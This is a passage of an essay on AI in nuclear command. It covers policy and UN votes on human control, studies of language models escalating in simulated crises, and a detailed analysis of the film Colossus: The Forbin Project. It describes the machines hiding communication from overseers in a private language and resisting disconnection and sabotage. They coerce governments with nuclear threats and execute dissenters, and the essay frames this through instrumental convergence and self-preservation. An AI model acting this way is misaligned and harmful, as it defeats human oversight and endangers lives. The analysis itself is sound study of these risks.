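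American policy goes somewhat further. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that no weapon fires without a person's decision. It extended this promise to every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers some of the work of warning of an attack and transmitting orders. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defense act that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The statement is law, but it is not a ban with penalties.

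According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Those same states were much less willing to let anyone else hold them to it. In late 2025 Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the weapons are gone. The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions and France opposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, as UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records. Every nuclear weapon state voted against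 it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

Some states that promised human control may have refused to vote for the resolution partly because it covers whole command systems, which have been full of automation for sixty years, and ties the demand to nuclear disarmament. The United States voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes American delegates warning of a "global governance regime", but they were objecting to a separate resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5, with Russia, Israel and North Korea also against. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

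The older treaties haven't filled the gap. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document, and so without a common rule on AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still describes the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons as one of the more promising areas for new agreements, partly because the usual forms of arms control are doing so badly.

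The newest hope is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing. The White House announced after Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026 that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents.

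Neither government appears to have put nuclear command on the agenda by name. The closest reference is a November remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That phrase may or may not cover nuclear weapons.

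Outside experts propose more definite rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese researcher, wants explicit rules against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson, an American researcher, wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that neither government has endorsed the proposals. Sisson has also told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Something like the 1963 hotline could carry that news, provided the incident didn't disable it.

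### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

These promises still allow machines to give advice. Defense ministries are starting to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for some of this advice, and researchers have begun to test how the models handle a nuclear crisis.

Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents occasionally replaced a nuclear action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible was told that the change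 was accidental.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model made a concession, however badly it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

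GPT-5.2's results bear on Yon's suggestion that Colossus should have had years of testing. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of its games. A tester who had seen only games without a deadline would have called it safe, even if it had not tried to deceive him.

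Payne offers several explanations for how casually the models treated nuclear weapons. One is that the models don't feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If that's right, the President in *Colossus* is wrong to present the machine's lack of fear to the world as a strength.

The rules of the game explain some of the violence, though. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession gave up points, while millions of simulated deaths barely counted against it. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadline games used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

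Jensen and colleagues found less aggressive behavior with a simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and had eight models choose from a fixed list of responses. They varied the countries and wording and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

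The gap between 95 percent and 2 percent is smaller than it seems, because Payne counted games and Jensen's group counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, nuclear weapons would still be used in nearly half of the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the roles and the way one side's escalation provoked the other's.

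Jensen's group had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and a multiple-choice question isn't much like a crisis. Neither limitation undermines their most worrying finding, which compares each model only with itself. When they put the same crisis question to the same model five times, shuffling only the order of the options, all five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the prompts. On 24 percent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, so an adviser to a president in a hurry, who would probably ask only once, could get either answer.

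## How Colossus and Guardian come to share a language

Colossus's first message warns its owners of another system they had missed and gives its coordinates in the Soviet Union, according to an account of the film on Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists. The two governments then connect the machines, lose track of what the machines are telling each other, and cut the line before either machine has fired a missile.

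### The discovery of Guardian

Nobody in the film quite trusts the message. Forbin suspects a fault, or a practical joke by one of his programmers. The President confirms with the Soviet ambassador that Guardian exists, then decides that a spy on Forbin's staff must have leaked the design. The film gives no sign of a spy, but in the novel there is one on the staff, Fisher. In the dialogue transcribed in *Colossus and the Singularity*, a mailing-list post by Fehlinger (2001), the defense secretary calls the message a bonus he hadn't realized they would get, and Forbin replies, "Neither did I."

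Forbin goes back to California to look for bugs. A diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds finishes in 6.45, about 170 times faster than expected. He later tells the President that the increase is roughly two hundredfold. Colossus can't alter its own hardware at this point, so Fehlinger infers that it has been rewriting its software. Fehlinger also thinks Forbin plays this down so much in his report that he comes close to lying to the President.

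In the novel, Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian. Hachette Australia's description of the book repeats the word "asks" for emphasis, because the computer Forbin built shouldn't be able to ask for anything. In the film, Colossus orders the connection. The programmers accuse each other of playing a joke and ignore the order. When nothing happens for half an hour, they laugh with relief, and one of them says, "Well, we're still boss."

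Colossus's wait for a line to Guardian was a poor test of who was in control. The two machines hadn't yet communicated, so Colossus had little to lose by waiting. Its patience didn't show what it would do if someone took away a working line.

### Why both governments say yes

The film's President agrees to Colossus's request because he hopes to spy on Guardian. Forbin tells him that they will learn a lot about the Soviet system if they set up "exactly what Colossus wants". In the novel, Forbin's reason is that the request seems to fit the computer's job. Colossus must decide whether the Soviet Union is attacking, so information about the machine that would carry out the attack is obviously useful to it. The Soviets agree too, and Hackaday presumes that they also hope to learn about the other side's computer. In the novel, Guardian has asked its own makers for the same thing.

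In his argument to the President, Forbin mentions only what the Americans would learn about Guardian, but the link also lets the Soviets learn about Colossus. If military secrets matter only as an advantage over the other side, one government's net gain from the link is the other's net loss, so they can't both come out ahead.

He doesn't make the better case for the link, which is that two countries whose computers can start a war might both be safer if the computers could check a false alarm with each other. The 1963 hotline served a similar purpose, but each government could read every word on it. Before connecting Colossus, somebody should have asked whether people could follow the conversation, and what they would do if they couldn't. A slow line with a person approving each message would have been a cautious way to begin.

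The President comes close to asking the most important question when he says, "What do you mean, what Colossus wants?" Forbin answers that it has found another system like itself and wants to know more. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain what Colossus would do with the knowledge, and the President doesn't press him. The request fits Colossus's defense mission, but a computer with plans of its own would also want to know about Guardian, so Forbin couldn't tell from the request whether Colossus was loyal.

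### From multiplication to gravitation

Once the line is open, the machines begin with 2 × 1 = 2, which amuses the people watching. They reach calculus in less than an hour. (Fehlinger attributes the remark about this to a programmer called Johnson, while Sci-fi interfaces attributes it to Forbin.) Fisher looks at a printout and finds good, sound calculus, but Forbin notices that it is "different". Johnson compares it to five years at Cal Tech in fifteen seconds. Soon Forbin, the country's leading computer expert, is reading something he says is way beyond him.

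He tells the President that a few hours with the printout have produced a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of "the Eddington theory of the expanding universe". In the novel, too, the machines advance beyond human science.

Colossus seems to do most of the teaching in the film. Forbin tells the head of the CIA that it must be sending Guardian back to school, and that the Russians must be furious. If he is right about the teaching, the Russians have reason to be pleased, because America's best computer is helping theirs improve much faster than it is improving itself. Fehlinger allows for another explanation, that Colossus is ahead only because its makers switched it on first.

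### Why start with mathematics?

Machines built in secret by two enemies might store and label information in completely different ways. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek essay, points out that Guardian is decentralized while Colossus is centralized, and says they find a "mathematical interlingua", a shared language that connects their separate ones. Arithmetic suits this purpose because it is the same in both countries and because the machine receiving it can check whether it has understood.

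Suppose Guardian already recognizes the numerals and the equals sign but doesn't know what "×" means. The line 2 × 1 = 2 rules out addition, which would give 3, but the sign could still mean multiplication, division, or raising 2 to a power. The next line, 2 × 2 = 4, rules out division, which would give 1. The third, 2 × 3 = 6, rules out powers, because 2 to the power of 3 is 8. Among these four meanings, only multiplication makes all three lines true, so Guardian learns the sign without a dictionary. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal took a similar approach in 1960, also starting with numbers, when he designed Lincos, a language for talking to beings on other planets.

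Arithmetic can't supply a word for "missile", though. To talk about the world, the machines need to refer to things they can both observe. Gravitation is a sensible next step because it acts on objects that both can measure. The film doesn't show how they get from gravitation to everything else.

Colossus and Guardian probably didn't need to start with the multiplication table. Colossus has been listening to the world's radio and satellite traffic, and it found Guardian before anyone connected them, so it could presumably have managed some Russian. The multiplication table may be there mostly for the audience, who can follow 2 × 1 = 2 and then feel how quickly the computers leave them behind.

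### Does the film show intelligence or only report it?

Noessel complains in his Sci-fi interfaces review that characters talk about Colossus's intelligence but the film doesn't really show it. For example, the audience learns that the mathematics is astonishing from the characters' words and reactions. He thinks this is more than a stylistic flaw, because viewers must rely mostly on these reports to judge whether Colossus knows what it's doing as it takes over.

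He is right about the science. "Finite absolutes", the subject that defeats Forbin, doesn't seem to be a real branch of mathematics. The confirmation of the British astronomer Arthur Eddington is worse, because Colossus has either confirmed that the universe is expanding, which astronomers had accepted for decades, or endorsed Eddington's own theory of how the expansion began, which was probably wrong. In that theory, the universe first stayed almost still for an enormously long time. The theory had little support left by 1970, because in 1965 radio astronomers had reported what looked like heat left over from a hot, dense beginning.

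The film could hardly show mathematics beyond human knowledge, since a screenwriter would have to work it out first. But it does give one good demonstration of Colossus's ability, when Colossus discovers Guardian. The Soviet ambassador confirms that Guardian exists, so the viewer doesn't need to understand how Colossus worked it out. The discovery doesn't show, though, that Colossus would be good at deciding how people should live.

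### The private language

After the calculus and the physics, the film's two machines settle on what the University of Southern California essay calls an "intersystem language" that only they can understand. This is more than another step in the same progression, because three separate things have changed since the morning, and each calls for a different response.

Colossus and Guardian communicate over a physical line, which people can cut. Both machines would still have the shared code that gives their signals meaning, and they could use it over any other line they found. Their messages have also become too fast and too advanced for people to follow, even where the notation is familiar. People could address this by slowing the machines down, or by recording the messages and studying them.

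When Fisher says the printout is beyond the knowledge of any human being, Forbin replies, "No it's not," because they can go back and analyze the whole thing, and it might become new knowledge for mankind. But people couldn't keep up at the rate Johnson gives, which is five years' study every fifteen seconds. An hour of conversation would contain 1,200 years' worth. A thousand mathematicians would need more than a year to get through that hour, and the machines would have been talking the whole time. Johnson is exaggerating, but even at a rate a hundred times slower, the same thousand people would need days for each hour of printout.

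The private code makes the record harder to use, but perhaps not useless. If Colossus taught Guardian the language entirely over the line, the printout contains everything Guardian needed to learn it. People who had kept the transcript from the first multiplication would have the same lessons, though they would learn much more slowly. Those lessons wouldn't be enough if the machines had also encrypted their messages. In 1976 the American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over an open line, such that an eavesdropper who hears the whole exchange still can't feasibly work out the key. A machine that was ahead of human mathematics in 1970 might well have thought of it.

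A private language doesn't prove that the machines are plotting anything. Two loyal computers with a lot of data to exchange might drop a notation designed for people to read simply because it is slow. Hackaday writes that the language "spooks" the world's leaders. They have good reason to be nervous even if the machines are innocent.

As long as people can read the exchange, they can change their minds about how dangerous it is. Suppose the President thinks there is a one in ten chance that the machines are discussing something dangerous. A page of harmless physics should make him less worried, and a list of missile silos should make him much more worried. Once the messages are unreadable, he can't tell physics from silos, so his estimate stays at about one in ten however long he watches. He also loses any warning the messages might have given him, so if the machines are planning something,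 he'll find out only when they do it.

The Cold War creates another problem, because neither leader can be sure that the other is equally baffled. If Soviet scientists had worked out the code, Moscow could be reading American secrets while pretending not to understand them.

The University of Southern California essay interprets the new language as a generational revolt. It argues that the computers, products of the science that followed the Second World War, rebel against their "parents" and set out to solve the Cold War on their own terms. This interpretation fits 1970, when many parents couldn't understand what their children were saying. It fits the machines less well, because young people in the late 1960s mostly wanted fewer rules, while World Control imposes strict ones, and Forbin's joke about school casts Colossus as the teacher rather than a rebellious child.

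The essay's other reading is that the film shows early anxiety about connecting "electronic brains", just months after ARPANET made its first connection. This reading is more useful because it doesn't depend on the computers resenting anybody. An operator in 1970 was used to a machine that took instructions from people and gave answers back to them. Colossus now gets information from another machine in a form its operators can't check, and that information may affect how it uses its missiles.

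### The decision to cut the line

In both versions, the leaders of the two enemy countries eventually worry that the machines are giving away military secrets. At least on this point, they trust each other more than they trust their own computers, and they agree to disconnect them.

In the film, Forbin strongly advises against cutting the link, as does Kuprin, the Soviet scientist who designed Guardian (Kupri in the novel). Kuprin says that dropping the lines could be very dangerous. By now the scientists know they don't understand what the machines are doing, but they also see that the machines want the link and control the missiles. The leaders have noticed only the risk of leaving the machines connected.

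Both risks were real, but the leaders had alternatives to cutting the line all at once. They could have told the machines to return to a notation people could read, or to send everything at the speed of a teleprinter. Colossus might have refused. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as "ignoring all commands" once it has found Guardian and developed ambitions of its own. A refusal would still have given the leaders a valuable warning while the machines had the link they wanted. But every extra minute might have given away more secrets, and leaders who feared that were unlikely to begin by asking the machines to slow down.

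Cutting the line leaves both machines with the code and everything they have already learned, and Colossus immediately starts looking for another route. The film shows the search on a large illuminated board. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Routing Board* (2019), Noessel suggests that Colossus may be trying every network it can reach, including telephone, radio, television and telegraph, and perhaps leaving messages for Guardian to pick up later. He finds the board much too slow, since each segment stays lit for nearly a second. He also wishes the film had Forbin explain that there is no indirect route, and that the trouble will start when Colossus realizes this.

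Forbin tells Kuprin that they can only hope the two machines aren't "too disappointed". Kuprin replies that they understand each other perfectly. Colossus demands the line back, and when the leaders refuse, it launches a missile.

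## How the linked computers force obedience, and why resistance fails

In the film, Colossus has fired a missile at an oil complex at Sayan-Sibirsk in Siberia, and Guardian has fired one at an air force base in Texas. Each machine could shoot down the missile approaching its own country, but both refuse until the leaders restore the link, according to Young's short plot outline. Probe/Search, a blog that compares the film with the novel, gives the American missile's flight time as 607 seconds. The Americans reconnect their end in time, and Colossus shoots down Guardian's missile. The Soviets are still trying to reconnect theirs when Colossus's missile destroys the complex and the town beside it.

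Colossus and Guardian need each other to force obedience. At first Colossus can launch its missiles but can't change their targets, which are in the Soviet Union, so it can't directly threaten Washington. Guardian can, and Colossus can threaten Moscow on Guardian's behalf. Each machine coerces its own government by letting the other's missile through.

The exchange destroys a Soviet town but doesn't start a war. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek, the Soviet leader doesn't retaliate because he knows that no person chose to attack him. Young thinks the strike raises tension between the two countries, but their governments start plotting together afterward, which fits poorly with that reading.

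### From deterrence to compellence

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. A country that makes a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the other side to move, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off its answer. Schelling warned that the other side can't obey if the deadline is too short and doesn't need to if it is too long. He also observed that compellence often means starting the punishment and stopping it only when the other side gives in, as with a missile already in flight that the machines can still shoot down.

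The weapon doesn't have to change at all. Under the earlier rule, deterrence works if *p* × C, the chance of retaliation times its cost, is greater than G, the attacker's gain. For compellence, *p* becomes the chance that the machine carries out its threat, and K, the cost of obeying, replaces G. People should obey if

*p* × C > K.

The missiles supply the same enormous C in both cases. The President handed them over as a deterrent, but they work equally well for forcing his own government to obey.

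For the first demand, K is small. Restoring the link may give away military secrets, but that is better than losing a town. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta quotes the Americans telling each other before the launch that yielding to this demand would make it "ten times, twenty times harder" to resist the next ones. They're right, but knowing this doesn't help them much. Suppose losing a city is a loss of 100, obeying each demand is a loss of 20, and Colossus has a 90 percent chance of firing if they refuse. They would then lose 90 on average by refusing, so they should obey every time. After five demands they have lost as much as a city is worth, and Colossus can still destroy the city. An early refusal would be worthwhile only if it had a good chance of ending the demands.

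Colossus isn't very good at making threats at first. It warns only that "action will be taken", without saying what or when, and the scientists think it is bluffing. The President replies that "we will not be threatened", but he might have answered differently if Colossus had named the town and the hour. Colossus also gives the Soviets too little time. Noessel objects in Sci-fi interfaces that it punished them while they were trying to comply. This is bad tactics as well as cruel, because people have less reason to obey if obeying might not save them. Even so, the Soviets seem to have decided to comply faster next time rather than conclude that obedience was useless.

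### The cover stories

Both governments in the film lie to their people about what happened. The President says that a missile test from an American submarine malfunctioned, that he issued an emergency warning for Texas, and that Colossus destroyed the missile safely. The Soviet Union says that a large meteorite destroyed the "small town" and that there may be 6,000 casualties. The Sci-fi interfaces overview puts the dead in the hundreds of thousands. That is too many for a small town, though the official figure may well be too low, since it comes from a false announcement.

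Both leaders probably lie to avoid a panic, but the lies also make it easier for them to give in. A government that yields to a deterrent threat can say it never meant to attack. Yielding to a compellent threat is usually more humiliating, because everyone can see the government doing what it has just refused to do. The leaders avoid that humiliation if the public never hears about the threat.

The cover stories keep the number of plotters small, which lowers the risk of a leak, but they hide nothing from Colossus, which knows what it fired. They also help Colossus, because it needs people for physical work, and those who service its missiles and install its cameras can't refuse to help a tyrant if they think they are working for a successful defense computer. The American story even makes Colossus a hero. Later, when World Control addresses the world, the film shows a boy in the crowd wearing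 a Colossus T-shirt. The secrecy also leaves other countries with no warning before Colossus turns the missiles on them.

### The line and the meeting in Rome

The leaders first tried to regain control by cutting the line between the computers. They assumed the machines would tolerate this, but the machines responded with missiles within minutes. The leaders had also agreed that neither side would resume transmitting without consulting the other. This rule made sense for two governments that didn't trust each other, but it was poorly suited to an ultimatum that expired in ten minutes. SFFWorld's reviewer expects that Colossus would do more damage today as part of the online web, where it would presumably also be harder to disconnect.

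Forbin then flies to Rome to meet Kuprin, Guardian's designer, in secret. The plan works only if Colossus doesn't miss him or his staff can cover for him. Colossus demands to know where he is, and the staff eventually tell it. It orders Forbin home and orders Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, threatening to destroy Moscow if they don't. The agents shoot Kuprin before Forbin can speak to him. Colossus later explains that Forbin's presence made Kuprin redundant. In the novel, the two designers do talk, but Guardian afterwards has its designer executed and beheaded for "anti-machine activities".

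The threat to Moscow can work even if Soviet officials are almost sure that Colossus is bluffing. About seven million people lived in the city in 1970, so a 1 percent chance that Colossus would fire means an expected 70,000 deaths if they refuse, compared with one if they obey. An official who counted only lives would give the order.

### Surveillance and the feigned affair

Colossus needs Forbin, so it keeps him prisoner. It orders cameras and microphones installed in his rooms and corridors, and sets a daily schedule for his meals and exercise. It even corrects the way he mixes a martini. Forbin knows it can analyze "every word, every syllable, every inflection", so he can't safely discuss anything at home.

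At his last unwatched meeting with his staff, held outdoors, Forbin asks his colleague Cleo Markham to pose as his mistress so that she can carry messages between him and the others. He picks her because she knows the machine as well as he does. He then has to persuade Colossus to give them privacy. It asks how many times a week he requires a woman, and when he says every night, it tells him that he has confused what he wants with what he requires. They settle on four nights. He and Markham must undress in front of the cameras before Colossus stops watching the bedroom.

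The plan assumes that Colossus can't tell a real affair from a fake one, and that it will keep its promise not to watch. Both assumptions seem to hold, and the fake affair becomes real. But the only evidence that Colossus keeps its promise is that the bedroom camera turns off. Noessel likes that the cameras' movements and red lights show people where Colossus is looking, but he points out that Colossus could use the same signals to deceive them.

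Even if the bedroom is private, conspiring there is very slow. With four visits a week, Forbin waits nearly two days on average for the answer to a question. Anything he and Markham decide also has to be carried out outside the bedroom. Probe/Search criticizes the film's plotters for briefing each other in the White House Situation Room, surrounded by telephones that Colossus can already tap. The novel's plotters are much more careful. They communicate only by courier and avoid the intelligence agencies in case an agency's report reaches Colossus indirectly, but Colossus still catches them.

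### The overload

Forbin concludes that Colossus has become too powerful to overload, and that sabotaging the machine itself is hopeless because his team spent "eleven thousand man years" making it impenetrable. His programmers try an overload anyway. During routine maintenance, they feed Colossus an ordinary-looking test program that they have altered to overload it. They assume that Colossus will accept a familiar program without examining it, and that they know how much it can handle. Their estimate is out of date, since Colossus had already become about two hundred times faster on its first day.

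Forbin is playing chess with Colossus when it tells him that the attempt has failed. It calls the attempt "a deliberate and premeditated act" and says the men who organized it are being executed as it speaks. Guards shoot them outside, where Forbin can see, and Colossus orders that the bodies stay in view for 24 hours before cremation. It also names the men's replacements.

Noessel suggests that Colossus kills dissenters because prisoners would use up resources and might keep a resistance alive. Colossus also loses some expertise by killing two of its programmers, but it must consider frightening the others more valuable. The executions are ordinary deterrence, since the remaining staff only have to refrain from sabotage.

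### The dummy triggers

Forbin's own plan is to disarm the missiles. Whenever one comes up for servicing, American and Soviet crews will replace its trigger with a dummy, so the missile will still fly but its warhead won't explode. The work will take three years. Colossus then announces that it has fused with Guardian and orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it doesn't yet control. Crews must realign the missiles by hand and service every warhead, so they can now replace the triggers much faster. The President is delighted and says that without its weapons Colossus is "just a souped-up adding machine".

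The plan assumes that Colossus can't tell a dummy trigger from a real one and won't notice anybody making the switch. By this time it has cameras in the silos. Even without them, the plotters would have needed extraordinary luck. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and each switch has a 99.9 percent chance of going unnoticed. The chance of getting through all 2,000 is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14 percent.

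Even if the crews disarmed nine missiles in ten, Colossus would still have 200 that worked, and it needs only one to destroy a city. It could also discover the plot at any time by trying to detonate a missile with a dummy trigger.

Colossus says it has been watching the crews, but it waits until its world broadcast to detonate two warheads in their silos. Noessel counts this as deception, because Colossus lets people believe they have beaten it. Waiting gave the crews time to disarm more missiles, but it also let the whole world see the punishment. The film leaves open whether the order to re-aim the missiles was a trap. It may have been just the next step in taking over, since countries without a defense computer had so far been free of Colossus's threats.

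### Differences between the novel and the film

The punishment for sabotage is much harsher in the novel.

| | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange | The machines destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands; the President's aide dies of fright | Colossus saves Texas; the missile that reaches Siberia kills up to 6,000, by the official count |
| Punishment for sabotaging the missiles | A Soviet missile destroys Los Angeles | Colossus detonates two warheads, one in each country, killing thousands |
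| Site of the new complex | Isle of Wight | Crete |

EBSCO's summary of the novel also says that Colossus has Los Angeles "vaporized". In Probe/Search's slightly different account, the Soviet missile is aimed at the sabotaged silo and destroys Los Angeles as well. Probe/Search says Colossus had to use a Soviet missile because the sabotage had worked and the American warhead wouldn't explode. If that's right, disabling one country's missile didn't help the plotters, because the machines could use the other country's.

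### Could people have called its bluff?

Colossus has little reason to bluff when it threatens to destroy a city, because the loss is small compared with a nuclear war. Its makers built it to prevent such a war, which isn't the same as keeping everyone alive, and a strike that nobody answers doesn't start one. Colossus later claims that killing thousands will save millions. By that reasoning, killing 6,000 people is justified if it lowers the chance of a war that would kill 100 million by more than 0.006 percentage points.

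A threat to kill everyone is harder to believe. *Evil AI @ The Movies* jokes that Colossus could have succeeded with one simple rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." The rule fails when only X can supply Y. If Colossus kills the only technicians who can build a computer, it won't get the computer. Colossus usually avoids this problem by threatening or killing people it can do without. It spares Forbin even when he is drunk and shouting at it. In the film, it also decides it can make its point without destroying a city of 1,750,000 people, which Forbin sarcastically calls "damn reasonable".

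Once the first missiles had flown, nobody could sensibly assume that Colossus would never fire. People could still have refused to work for it. If every crew stopped servicing missiles and every builder stopped building, Colossus couldn't re-aim its weapons or expand, and the missiles would eventually stop working. But that might take years, and Colossus could destroy a city every day until then. The strikers could lose thirty cities in the first month, and they would have to stay united throughout. The refusal would also have to be public, so the governments would first have to admit that their meteorite story was false.

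Colossus needed people to work for it, and they might have done better to use that work for bargaining than for resistance. Forbin wins the only concession anyone gets from Colossus, four private nights, by asking for it. The governments could have offered to build the new complex somewhere with fewer people to move. Colossus had the missiles and could have refused, but nobody in the film makes the offer.

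## From preventing war to ruling the world

Near the end of the film, Colossus reminds people that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war." It says that it has succeeded, and that it won't permit war because war is wasteful and pointless. The President would have agreed with this on the day Forbin switched the machine on. Since then Colossus has killed thousands of people and taken over the American and Soviet governments, which it regards as part of preventing war.

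### The machine's argument

Colossus never explains its reasoning step by step. The magazine Strange Horizons gives the main idea in its account of the film: a computer that must achieve world peace has to control humanity, because no other creature causes so much war. The whole argument probably runs like this:

1. Colossus exists to prevent war.
2. People start wars.
3. People who can fire the missiles, or interfere with Colossus, can start another one.
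4. So people must not be able to do either.
5. So Colossus must govern people.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute. People do start wars, and the two leaders spend much of the film trying to get their missiles back. The argument is weaker when it moves from taking away people's power to start a war to governing everything they do. Colossus could keep the missiles, guard itself and leave the rest alone. But people can also fight with tanks, and a factory that makes tractors can make tanks. A machine that wants to be certain of preventing war therefore has a reason to watch the factories, and then the people who run them, with no obvious place to stop.

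Some invented figures show why it wouldn't stop. Say the yearly chance of a major war is 1 percent if people keep their weapons, 0.1 percent if Colossus takes only the weapons, and 0.01 percent if it governs everything. The chance of at least one war in a century is then

- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent with the weapons in human hands,
- 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 percent without them,
- 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent under Colossus's full rule.

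Many people would give up the weapons to cut the risk of war from 63 percent to 10. Far fewer would give up everything else to cut it from 10 to 1, because they would weigh those nine points against the life they were losing. A machine whose only goal is to prevent war has nothing to weigh against them, so it would choose full rule even if that lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a point.

Colossus's argument omits its makers' intention from the first line. The President wanted peace so that he could pursue other goals, such as dealing with famine, and he assumed his country would go on governing itself. Colossus treats peace as the whole purpose. In the words of the University of Sydney review, "The imperative of its code is to prevent war. PERIOD."

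The President's aim was also narrower than preventing war, since he only wanted to deter an attack on his own side. A machine that did only this would have no reason to care who ran Washington. The film doesn't show how this aim widened to preventing war. Perhaps Forbin's team gave Colossus the wider aim because the two sounded the same, or perhaps Colossus widened the aim itself.

### Instrumental goals

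Decades later, writers on artificial intelligence described how a machine could seize power while still pursuing the modest goal it started with. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal won't necessarily be harmless. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. He argued that such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources.

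*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine needn't be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because these are useful for almost any aim. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would still have a reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself.

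Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He pointed out that people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because filing saves them trouble with everything else they want. A machine can likewise protect itself without fearing death. If its goal lies partly in the future and it can better achieve that goal by still existing, it has a reason to keep existing.

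The wording of Colossus's task matters because the job of preventing war never ends, which gives Colossus a reason to exist forever. Kahn's imaginary doomsday computer would have no such reason, because it only has a rule for what to do after an attack.

Colossus pursues all five of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list:

| Instrumental goal | What Colossus does |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Punishes every attempt to overload or disarm it |
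| Keeping its final goal | Ignores its makers' commands and designs a successor that also forbids war |
| Greater intelligence | Speeds up its own thinking on the first day and demands a link to Guardian |
| Better technology | Gives people specifications for its cameras, its voice and a larger computer |
| Resources | Takes control of more weapons and clears an island for its new complex |

The second row has the least evidence, because people in the film try only to stop Colossus, not to change its goals. Noessel gives a similar list in Sci-fi interfaces and adds control over people through murder. He finds it strange that the takeover surprises Forbin, whose team had done nothing to prevent it. This criticism is a little harsh, since a scientist in 1970 had no such list to consult.

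Bostrom's account also explains why Colossus claims to have achieved its object yet immediately orders a much larger computer. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, because being slightly surer is always worth something to it if nothing else matters. Colossus can likewise always become slightly surer of peace, so it still has a use for a larger computer.

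The larger computer also makes the old one obsolete, and by the second novel the original machines have become what Jones calls "mere weapon controlling outstations" of their successor. A human tyrant would be unlikely to order his own replacement, but Bostrom suggests that software which can copy itself or change bodies may give priority to preserving its goal over preserving a particular machine. Being replaced does not harm Colossus's goal if the successor keeps the peace better.

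### Did Colossus obey its orders or wake up?

There are two common readings of Colossus's takeover. The Next Reel, a film podcast, calls Colossus "the machine that did exactly what it was asked" and finds it frightening because it never malfunctions. In SF Encyclopedia's account, Colossus and Guardian exchange information, and soon afterwards Colossus "gains consciousness and attempts to take over the world".

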